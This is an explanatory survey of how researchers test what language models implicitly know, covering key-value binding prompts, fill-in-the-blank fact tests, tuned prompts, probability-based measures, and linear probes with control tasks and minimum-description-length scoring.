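# Probing what language models implicitly know, and how much of it survives in complex prompts

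## What does it mean for a language model to know something implicitly?

A language model is a program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. In doing so, it produces many lists of numbers, which can contain information about the prompt or the world that its answer doesn't show. Researchers look for this implicit information in two ways. In elicitation by prompting, they question the model and study its answers and the probabilities it assigns to them. In probing, they train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a chosen property from the model's internal numbers. Much of this research tests whether a model that answers wrongly lacked the information or had it but failed to use it, and whether that changes as prompts get longer and more complex.

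Take a prompt that gives four people a task each, goes on to something else, and then asks about one of them:

> clerk: paint
> pilot: carry
> baker: measure
> guard: fold
> (some lines of unrelated text)
> The task for baker is:

The right answer is "measure". The people are the keys, and the link between a key and its word is a binding. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested 16 public models on this task in *Legible Failures*. Each prompt contained eight pairs, 64 random tokens as filler and a question about one randomly chosen key. They drew new pairs for every prompt, so a model could not know the bindings from training. With K pairs, a random guess among the words in the prompt is right one time in K, or one in eight in their experiment and one in four in the baker example.

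### From the prompt to the answer

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with an identifying number. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token, learned in training and often thousands of entries long, and passes it through a stack of layers.

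Every layer does two things, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out. An attention step gathers material from the current token and the tokens before it, and a feed-forward step transforms the result. The model adds both outputs to the list it already had:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attentionₗ + feedforwardₗ

Here hₗ is the hidden state, the list of numbers for one token at layer l. Attention adds context to this state. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the state for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

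Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the hidden states over "baker: measure" cannot depend on the later question. The model can combine the pairs with the name in the question only at the question's own tokens. It predicts the first token of its answer from the hidden state at the last of these, the colon. Many probing experiments therefore read this hidden state, called the last-token state.

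To make the prediction, the model takes the last-token state at the top layer, rescales it and multiplies it by a matrix. The result is one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits s into probabilities that sum to one:

p(v) = exp(sᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(sᵤ)

If "measure" had a logit of 3, "carry" a logit of 2 and all other tokens logits low enough to ignore, their probabilities would be about 0.73 and 0.27. The software running the model then picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and repeats the process.

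Many numbers go into the choice of a single token, and what we can find in them depends on how we read them. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained a correction for each layer that maps its hidden states to the model's eventual prediction. With this correction, the model's final prediction already ranked first at about 20% of positions in the earliest layers, and at 35% roughly a fifth of the way through the layers. In two models of 32 billion parameters, they also applied the model's own final readout to the same intermediate states, and found almost nothing until the late layers.

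### Stored knowledge and context information

The baker prompt contains its own answer, but to complete "The capital of France is" correctly, a model must draw on stored knowledge, which training has left in its weights. Context information is information that the model gets from the prompt it is reading. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two by where they are held, with stored knowledge in the weights and context information in vectors that the model computes as it reads and caches for later tokens, without changing the weights.

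In practice, models mix stored knowledge with information from the prompt. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore a supplied text when it conflicts with what they learned in training. The answer alone does not always show which source the model used. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) uses a behavioural rule that counts any content the prompt entails as contextual and everything else as stored. The rule is easy to apply, but if the prompt mentions that Paris is the capital, it counts "Paris" as contextual even when the model would have given that answer anyway. A probe has the same difficulty, since both kinds of information reach the answer through the hidden states. Randomly drawn pairs avoid this problem, because any link between the baker and "measure" came from the prompt.

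### Three tests of knowing

Probes and fill-in-the-blank tests have separate origins. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier to each layer of a finished image-recognition network. They compared these probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without altering what they measure. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error in naming the pictured object fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer probed. The error fell because more of the information about the object was in a form that a linear classifier could use. A layer that computes only from the layer below cannot add information about the object. In a language model, this limit applies to all the hidden states of a layer together, since a single token's state can gain information from other tokens through attention. The fill-in-the-blank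 tests came from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), who counted a fact as known if a model could supply the missing word in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". They regarded their scores as a lower bound, since another wording might have worked better. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) then put passages of text in front of such sentences and measured how the predictions changed.

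Three meanings of "know" have come out of this work, and each gives a different test of the baker prompt.

**The model states it.** The test is whether the model outputs "measure". Even this test needs a rule for how many attempts to allow and which wordings to use. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one of two tasks that restore the fact's original Wikipedia context. It counts the fact as known only if the model answers each of four differently phrased questions about it correctly more than half the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of facts when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. A small change in wording can also change the answer. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen2.5-72B for the word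 that means a belief in conducting foreign relations without consulting other countries. The model answered "isolationism" all 21 times. When told that the word begins with "u", it gave the correct answer, "unilateralism", in all 20 samples.

**The model gives it high probability.** The experimenter reads the probability of "measure", whichever token the model produced, and may check whether it reaches the one-in-four level of a blind guess. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) found that models' answers to questions about language were a poorer guide to their linguistic knowledge than direct probability measurements, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of ignorance. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses rankings instead. It defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each made of one right and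 one wrong answer, in which the right answer scores higher. If the model prefers "carry" to "measure" but ranks "measure" above "paint" and "fold", its answer is wrong, but its knowledge by this definition is two thirds. The scores can come from the model's probabilities or from a probe, so the same definition can be used for both.

**A probe can decode it.** The experimenter collects last-token states from many prompts of the same form, trains a probe to predict the right word, and tests it on new prompts. The word is decodable if the probe beats a stated baseline, here one in four. But a probe could also score well by detecting only which words were present, or which came last. Ravulapalli and colleagues therefore kept the pairs fixed and changed only the key in the question. When the question asks about the clerk instead of the baker, a probe that reads the binding has to switch from "measure"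 to "paint". *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which applies probes to questions about cause and effect, similarly defines "encode" to require that the readout recover the right answer, reverse when the evidence reverses, and do better than control directions, which must stay at chance.

What the probe has to predict also matters. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave models 100 key-value pairs of long random identifiers and asked for the value that belonged to one key. Their probes almost always identified the right pair's position in the list, even when the model's answer was wrong, and they called this "know but don't tell". But the model had to write out the value, while the probe only had to predict the position, and a model could well know the position without knowing the value.

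*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) shows how much the tests' results differ on the same prompts. The paper tested Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on 400 prompts with six pairs each, at several points in its training. At the last of these points, the model still chose the wrong word on 272 prompts, which divide as follows.

| Wrong answers at the end of training | Right word has probability of at least 1/6 | Right word has lower probability |
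|---|---|---|
| Probe finds the right word | 78 | 147 |
| Probe misses it | 7 | 40 |

The model's output was wrong in all 272 cases, but the probe succeeded on 225 of them, mostly where the probability test failed. Early in training, by contrast, both tests failed on 221 of 330 wrong answers. The seven cases in which only the probability test succeeded show that a probe can miss things too. A low probability for the right word also doesn't prove that the logits contain no information about it, since a decoder could still use their whole pattern, as Ravulapalli and Chadha point out.

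None of the three tests settles whether "know" is the right word. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) applies five philosophical definitions to language models, and even the simplest, true belief, excludes a lucky guess, because a guess is not a belief. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, instead asks when an internal state represents something, and gives four conditions that together suffice: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit this information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A successful probe shows that a state carries information, but not that the model uses it. To test the other three conditions, an experimenter has to intervene, for instance by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a hidden state during a run and checking whether the answer changes.

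### What makes a prompt complex

"Complex" covers several quantities, and a small edit to the baker prompt is enough to change each of them.

| Quantity | Edit |
|---|---|
| Length | Put a paragraph of filler above the first pair |
| Distance to the relevant text | Move "baker: measure" to the top of the list |
| Number of facts | Add "tailor: wash" |
| Number of instructions | Add "Answer in capital letters" |
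| Competing values | Put "baker: fold" above the list, for the later line to overwrite |
| Steps of inference | Change the baker's line to "baker: same task as the pilot" |

Some edits change more than one quantity. Adding the tailor's line makes the prompt slightly longer and, if it goes below the baker's, pushes the baker's line further from the question. It also lowers the chance of guessing correctly from one in four to one in five, so a small drop in accuracy might only reflect fewer lucky guesses. Ravulapalli and colleagues set the number of pairs and the amount of filler separately. They used eight pairs with 64 filler tokens in one experiment and six pairs with 256 in another, and they warn against comparing accuracy between the two experiments.

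Some evidence suggests that a longer input does not always make a task harder. *LLM Complexity* (2026) derives a measure of difficulty from the reasoning that models write out before they answer. As the input grew, this measure stayed level for easy tasks and rose for harder ones. The number of inference steps also matters, separately from length. *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* (2024) studied prompts in which several entries match the query. At the first matching entry, probes could decode that entry but not the second or third, which suggests that the model retrieves them one after another. A request for everyone whose task is "measure" may therefore be harder than a request for the baker's task, even when the list is the same.

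*Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) nevertheless reduces prompt complexity to one number. Its Prompt Complexity Metric is a weighted sum of five terms, for vocabulary, sentence structure, spread of meaning, number of components and task difficulty. The weights are adjustable, so which of two prompts ranks as more complex can depend on the weights chosen. The metric also misses some of the edits above. The vocabulary term is the average rarity of the words and the sentence term is the average depth of the grammatical structure, so moving the baker's line to the top changes neither. Adding filler made of common words would lower the vocabulary term while making the prompt longer. And if accuracy did fall as the total rose, the person writing the prompt couldn't tell from the total whether to cut the filler, move the baker's line or spell out the missing step.

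## How much can be learned just by asking the model?

Anyone who can prompt a model can test what it knows by asking, whereas a probe needs access to hidden states, which many companies keep private. An experimenter can also learn more than a single answer shows by repeating the question or reading the probabilities of several possible answers.

### From blanks to probabilities

LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank test by Petroni and colleagues, breaks each fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. Each relation has a handwritten template, such as "[X] was born in [MASK]", in which the subject's name replaces [X]. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank, and its answer counts as right if the correct word has the highest probability. The part of LAMA that most follow-up work used has 41 relations, with up to 1,000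 facts for each. BERT, an early model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides, got 31.1% of these facts right with the handwritten templates.

When a model samples its answers at random, a single answer may be a fluke, so experimenters repeat the question. If the right answer has probability p, then n independent samples contain it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, this probability is 0.8% with eight samples and 63% with 1,000. Calderon and colleagues drew eight answers to each question, and Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000.

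With access to the model's probabilities, an experimenter can skip the sampling and score any candidate answer directly. The probability of an answer a, made of tokens a₁ to aₙ, to a question q is a product:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 scores their product, 0.2. Longer answers tend to score lower because they multiply more numbers below one, so some studies take the nth root, where n is the number of tokens (here giving about 0.45). Another method is to show the model a candidate answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of "True". None of this is needed for one-word answers, and *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) suggests comparing the probabilities of "Paris", "London" and "Berlin" after "The capital of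 France is".

### What a wrong answer leaves open

A wrong answer shows only that one wording of the question failed, and another might have worked. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) gives an example of how much the wording can matter. BERT answered "bishop" for 9.5% of people with the template "[X] has the position of [MASK]", and for 50.9% when "a" was inserted before the blank.

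Newer models seem less sensitive to wording. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and found no significant difference in scores between questions worded closely after Wikipedia and natural rephrasings. Scores did depend on the direction of the question and how well known the fact was. Of the facts that GPT-5 could reproduce in their original context, it recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed it. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder. Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce 94.5% of facts from the least-read Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-read ones, but it recalled only 63.3% of the former, against 84.6% of the latter. When allowed to reason before answering, reasoning models recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but failed to recall directly.

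Strict scoring can also hide what a model knows. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented diaries and then asked for all of one writer's entries. A model that reproduced four out of five entries scored zero.

All this supports reading such scores as a lower bound on what the model knows, as Petroni and colleagues did. But that assumes the right answers come from knowledge, and BERT can also raise its score by guessing, for example that people with Italian-sounding names were born in Rome.

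### Tuned prompts

If handwritten templates give only a lower bound, better templates should raise it. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues introduced LPAQA, which collects alternative wordings by text mining and paraphrasing, then keeps those that work best on a separate set of training facts. It raised BERT's score from 31.1% to 34.1%. AutoPrompt, by Shin and colleagues, swapped in whichever words most raised the probability of the right answers, whether or not the result was English, and reached 42.2%. OptiPrompt, by Zhong and colleagues, replaced the template's words with lists of numbers like those the model normally looks up for each word. It tuned these numbers while keeping the model fixed, and reached 48.6%.

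Some test answers could be predicted from the training facts, even though the two sets concerned different subjects. Zhong and colleagues found that always guessing a relation's most common training answer was right 17.3% of the time. A Naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often words in the subject's name go with each answer, got 24.6% without using a language model. For manufacturers it got 62.0%, since a name like "Chevrolet Impala" contains the maker.

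Tuned prompts can pick up the same patterns. For the relation "position held", AutoPrompt produced the prompt "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated [MASK]", and BERT filled the mask with "bishop" for every person.

To separate learning from recall, Zhong and colleagues first tuned prompts on a copy of BERT with random weights, which has no stored knowledge. OptiPrompt still got 19.9% right on a slightly smaller test set, mostly by producing the most common answer. AutoPrompt got none right, but that doesn't show that it learns nothing from the training facts, because prompts are harder to tune on a random network. They then labelled a test fact "easy" if it could be predicted from the training facts by Naive Bayes or by a BERT retrained after randomising either all its weights or just its word vectors, and "hard" if it could not.

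| Prompts | Right on easy facts | Right on hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beat the handwritten templates by 26.7 points on easy facts and 2.4 on hard ones, so most of its apparent gain in recall may have come from learning. OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on the hard facts, which is better evidence that it brought out stored knowledge. But the split between easy and hard facts is rough, because some hard facts may follow from patterns that the controls missed, and BERT may well have known some of the easy ones.

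### Asking about language, or reading the probabilities

Asking a model a question tests both what it knows and whether it can report what it knows. Hu and Levy measured the effect of this extra demand by testing the same linguistic knowledge with and without a question. For instance, one can compare the probabilities the model gives to "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Or one can quote the phrase, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of the same two words as answers. If the model handled the question perfectly, the results would be identical.

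They ran four tasks on six models, three versions of Flan-T5 and three of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, with three wordings of each question.

| Task | Material | Direct measurement | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 simple sentences, 222 news items | Probability of the true last word | What comes next? |
| Choose between two words | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow/interview" | Which word is more probable | Which is likelier? |
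| Judge one sentence | 735 pairs, one grammatical and one not | Which sentence is more probable | Is this good English? |
| Compare two sentences | The same 735 pairs | The same | Which is better? |

Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. The two methods' scores also agreed less as the task became less like predicting the next word, and as the question's wording moved further from simply presenting the sentence. Showing both sentences at once helped every model that scored above chance. The clearest exception to the general pattern came from a preliminary test of GPT-3.5 in Mandarin, where questioning the model identified the better sentence 80% of the time and direct measurement only 60%. Neither method alone is therefore a reliable test of what a model lacks. Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide their token probabilities.

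A more recent experiment shows that a model's answer can lose information that is still present in its probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and a single edit had made the other half invalid. The model answered YES for all 1,200.

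Yet its margin, the YES logit minus the NO logit, was higher for the valid conclusion than for the invalid one in about 89% of pairs. If the margin is 5 for a valid conclusion and 3 for an invalid one, the model answers YES to both because both margins are above zero. Subtracting 4 from each would make both answers right. A correction of this kind, fitted on logical structures other than those tested, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt instead raised it to 81.9%, without access to the probabilities.

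A probe ranked about 96% of the pairs correctly in this model, so the margin had not captured all the available information. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the margin reached 98% and the probe was less than one percentage point better. For yes-or-no questions about a text in the prompt, a probe may therefore add little to a proper reading of the probabilities. Open questions about stored facts are harder to test this way because they have many possible answers to compare.

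### Measuring the change when a fact is supplied

The rank of the right answer doesn't reflect most of the model's probabilities. A model that gives "Michelle" a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.3, just ahead of "Hillary", both rank it first. *Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Pezeshkpour, 2023) therefore compares the whole distribution before and after supplying the fact. As Megagon Labs summarises the idea, a model knows a fact if supplying it leaves the model's uncertainty unchanged. The fact can be added to the prompt ("Barack Obama is married to Michelle Obama. Barack Obama is married to …") or to the weights, by further training.

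One measure uses entropy, the uncertainty in a distribution P:

H(P) = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

The measure is the entropy before the fact is supplied minus the entropy afterwards. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution before, P, and the distribution after, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

Both are close to zero when the model already knew the fact. An example with three imaginary models shows where they differ. Each model chooses between "Michelle", "Hillary" and "Laura" and, once given the fact, assigns them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Logarithms are to base 2, so the results are in bits.

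| Model before the fact is supplied | Michelle, Hillary, Laura | Fall in entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsure | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Confidently wrong | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0 | 2.10 |

For the unsure model, entropy falls from 1.50 to 0.92 bits. For the confidently wrong model, it doesn't change, because entropy depends on how spread out the probabilities are and not on which name has which probability. The KL divergence for that model is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.1) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.8) + 0 = 2.4 − 0.3 = 2.1 bits, so it does reflect the mistake.

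To test the measures on facts that a model knew to different degrees, Pezeshkpour trained BERT and another model, T5, on sentences with more and more words missing, from "John is married to Niki" down to "William Sophia". He then checked how often each measure identified the better-taught fact in a pair. Ranking was right 51.6% of the time for BERT and 30.9% for T5, entropy 72.2% and 66.4%, and KL divergence 74.5% and 67.8%. In practice, KL divergence was only slightly more accurate than entropy.

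When the fact is added to the prompt, both measures are zero if the model ignores it, just as they are if the model already knew it perfectly. In tests on two larger models, the right answer sometimes stayed out of the top five even after the prompt had stated it, and about 80% of these failures concerned places or languages. It therefore makes sense to check that the model answers correctly once the prompt contains the fact.

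### Facts that asking doesn't bring out

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether models store facts that the usual ways of asking don't reveal. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing. They then scored every candidate by its probability, by its length-adjusted probability, by the probability of "True", and with a probe trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

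One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Two of the candidate answers were right and four were wrong, which made eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Plain probability ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, the length-adjusted version in two, "True" in five and the probe in all eight.

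Across all questions, the probe ordered on average a 40% larger share of pairs correctly than the best other score did. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the right answer had not come up in 1,000 samples. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when right answers missing from the samples were added by hand.

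It is less clear how much of this no question could have elicited. The study used one wording per question, and Calderon and colleagues suggest that such hidden facts may come out in the right context. The probe was also trained, unlike the other scores, so it is open to the same objection as tuned prompts. Naive Bayes, for example, got 62% on manufacturers from names alone, and a probe could likewise learn to favour "Volvo" when the product's name contains it. But the probe also beat the other scores on spouses and authors, where names should reveal less about the answer.

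None of these studies checked whether the facts had been in the training data. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) could check this in *LUMOS* because they used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. They counted how often each person, place or other entity appeared in that text, then wrote four-option questions about frequent entities and about those that appeared exactly once. The table compares the models' answers with the choices of a classifier that reads their hidden states.

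| Model size | Frequent: answers | Frequent: classifier | Seen once: answers | Seen once: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 86.5% | 90.8% | 53.6% | 75.7% |
| 13 billion | 87.7% | 91.3% | 60.9% | 77.5% |
| 32 billion | 92.2% | 93.0% | 68.2% | 79.4% |

For the smallest model, the paper's headline figures are 84% inside the model and 54% in its answers, a larger gap than the one in the table. But the 84% is the average score that another probe gave to correct answers, not the share of questions answered correctly. On the table's fairer comparison, the gap for entities seen once shrinks from 22 points to 11 as the models grow. Some of that gap may come from how the answers were collected. Ten of the eleven answers to each question were random samples, which lowers a model's accuracy when it gives the right option only a slightly higher probability, while the classifier always takes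 its top choice.

Ye and colleagues also asked about events from after the models' release. The smallest model's answers and the classifier were about equally accurate on one set of these questions, at 34% and 35%, but on the other set the model got 33% and the classifier 53%. Stored knowledge of the events can't explain that 20-point lead, which is almost as large as the classifier's lead on entities seen once. The classifier may have used clues in the questions and answer options, and if so, it could have done the same with facts the model had seen.

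## How does a probe work, and when can its score be believed?

As Ye and colleagues' results suggest, a probe's high score can come from what the model knows, from clues in the prompts, or from what the probe learned in its own training. To tell these apart, we need to look at how a probe gets its score.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether the last-token state of the baker prompt contains the right word. The probe has to predict the word bound to the key in the question. The experimenter writes a few thousand prompts of this form with freshly drawn pairs, runs the model on each, and saves the last-token state at every layer. The experimenter then splits the prompts into separate training, validation and test sets.

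For each layer, the experimenter fits a linear probe to the training set:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the hidden state, W is a matrix with one row for each possible word, and b has one number for each word. A word's score is the sum of the numbers in h, weighted by that word's row of W, plus its number in b. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, just as it does with the model's logits. Training adjusts W and b to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p(right word) over the training prompts.

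In a made-up example, the hidden state has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and b is zero. The row for "measure" is (1, 0), the row for "carry" is (0, 1), and the rows for "paint" and "fold" are (0, 0). The scores are then 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the probabilities are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The right word is "measure", so the loss on this prompt is −ln 0.61, or about 0.49. A probe that gave each word a probability of 0.25 would have a loss of about 1.39.

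Real hidden states are much longer. With 2,560 numbers in each state and 25 possible words, W has 64,000 entries. A probe that large can fit a few thousand training prompts almost perfectly without learning a pattern that holds for other prompts. Experimenters therefore add a penalty for large weights and judge the probe only on prompts that weren't used in training.

Researchers use the validation set to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty. If they used the test set instead, the best score among 36 layers would be partly due to luck. Ravulapalli and Chadha discarded one of their earlier plots for this reason.

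When examples are scarce, the result also depends on which of them land in the test set. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used only 444 programming tasks. The probe predicted from the last-token state whether the first program Qwen3-4B wrote for a task would pass its tests. Di Cicco repeated the procedure on 50 random splits, each with 80% of the tasks for training, and chose the layer and penalty anew inside each training set. Layer 30 was chosen 16 times and layer 29 13 times, but each of the eight layers tried was chosen at least twice. Their scores were nearly the same, so a single split would have given little evidence about which layer was best.

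### What counts as chance

Ravulapalli and Chadha drew their words from a pool of 25 and put six pairs in each prompt. A random guess from the whole pool is right 4% of the time, while a random guess among the six words in the prompt is right 16.7% of the time. A test of binding should use the second baseline, 1/K for K pairs, because a probe can reach it by detecting only which words are present. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the probe was right about 38% of the time, which is 9.6 times the whole-pool baseline but only 2.3 times the six-word baseline. This is still well above chance, since random guesses among six words would nearly always score between 13% and 20% on 400 test prompts.

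A failed probe can appear to succeed if its score is compared with too low a baseline. Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained probes to predict the final value of a variable in real Python programs. The probes scored roughly 28–37%, about three times the 10% expected from guessing among all possible values. But guessing among only the values that appeared in the program would be right about 31% of the time, so the probes may have detected only which values appeared.

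Chance accuracy is 25% with four pairs and 12.5% with eight, so a probe that scores 50% with four pairs and 25% with eight is at twice the chance level both times.

When one class is larger than the other, a probe's accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of always predicting the larger class. Qwen's first program failed on 266 of Di Cicco's 444 tasks, so a probe that always predicted failure would be right 60% of the time. Di Cicco instead reports the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

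### Could the probe have learned the task itself?

Suppose the last-token state held the whole list of pairs and, separately, the name in the question. A strong enough probe could learn to look up the baker's task itself, so its success wouldn't show that the model had done the lookup. A linear probe can't do this in general, because it only adds up weighted numbers, and the lookup has to count "measure" only if the question names the baker. A small neural network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), can learn such conditions.

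Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this problem. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to predict the part of speech of a word from its hidden state, choosing among 45 tags such as noun and adjective. They then made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. In this task "cat" might always be a preposition. The rules of English don't help with such tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

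selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones. Because it could memorise so many random tags, its high accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting it to ten hidden units barely lowered its accuracy on real tags and made it much more selective. Dropout, a common way to restrain networks by switching off random units during training, did not consistently make it more selective.

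The control works only if each word keeps the same tag wherever it appears. If the experimenter drew a new tag each time, no probe could predict the tags in unseen sentences, and even a probe that can memorize a tag for every word would look selective.

Selectivity can also change which layer seems best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, at 97.2% against 96.6%, but less selective, at 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word itself easier to identify, and that the probe used this as a shortcut to the word's part of speech.

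These results favour simple probes, but a simple probe can miss information that is there. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict the grammatical parent of each word, an MLP was right 92.3% of the time and a simpler probe was right 89.0% of the time. Some of the information about sentence structure may be in a form that the simpler probe can't use. But the same MLP got 93.0% on the control task, so its lead could also come from its greater capacity to learn.

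Control tasks rest on the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. In its method, the language model itself produces the tags in response to a tuned prompt. The method got 74.5% of random tags right, about 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that a probe's score comes entirely from what the probe itself learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, also treats low selectivity as inconclusive.

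A control is most useful when it lets the probe use the shortcut that the experimenter suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied hidden states from a model's written reasoning into runs where the model had to answer directly, and trained probes to predict which states would lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning led to the right answer more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffled the labels only among states from the same position, which kept that shortcut available. The probes trained on the real labels beat these control probes in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

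### How much effort the probe needs

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needs ten examples and the other ten thousand. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that accounts for this difference. They treat probing as a communication problem in which a sender, who has the hidden states and the right labels, must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the hidden states. If a probe gives the right label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits for p = 0.9. The receiver also needs the probe, which adds to the total number of bits.

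The online code accounts for the probe indirectly:

1. Send a first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Let both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Send the next block with this probe's probabilities.
4. Retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until no labels remain.

The total description length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

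where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 prompts and four possible words. Without a probe, the labels take 2 bits each, or 2,000 bits in all. With a probe, the first block of 100 labels still takes 200 bits. A probe trained on these gives the right word a probability of 0.5, so the next 300 labels take 300 bits. After retraining on all 400, it gives the right word a probability of 0.8, and the last 600 labels take 193 bits. The total is 693 bits. If the word were harder to find, the probe might learn nothing from the first 100 labels and still reach 0.8 after 400. The middle block would then take 600 bits, bringing the total to 993, even though both probes ended up equally good.

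The variational code includes the cost of the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(label | h)]

In this formula, α is a distribution over the weights that sender and receiver agree on before training, β is the distribution after training, and E is the average over weights drawn from β. Weights take few bits to send if training has hardly moved them from α or if they don't need to be exact.

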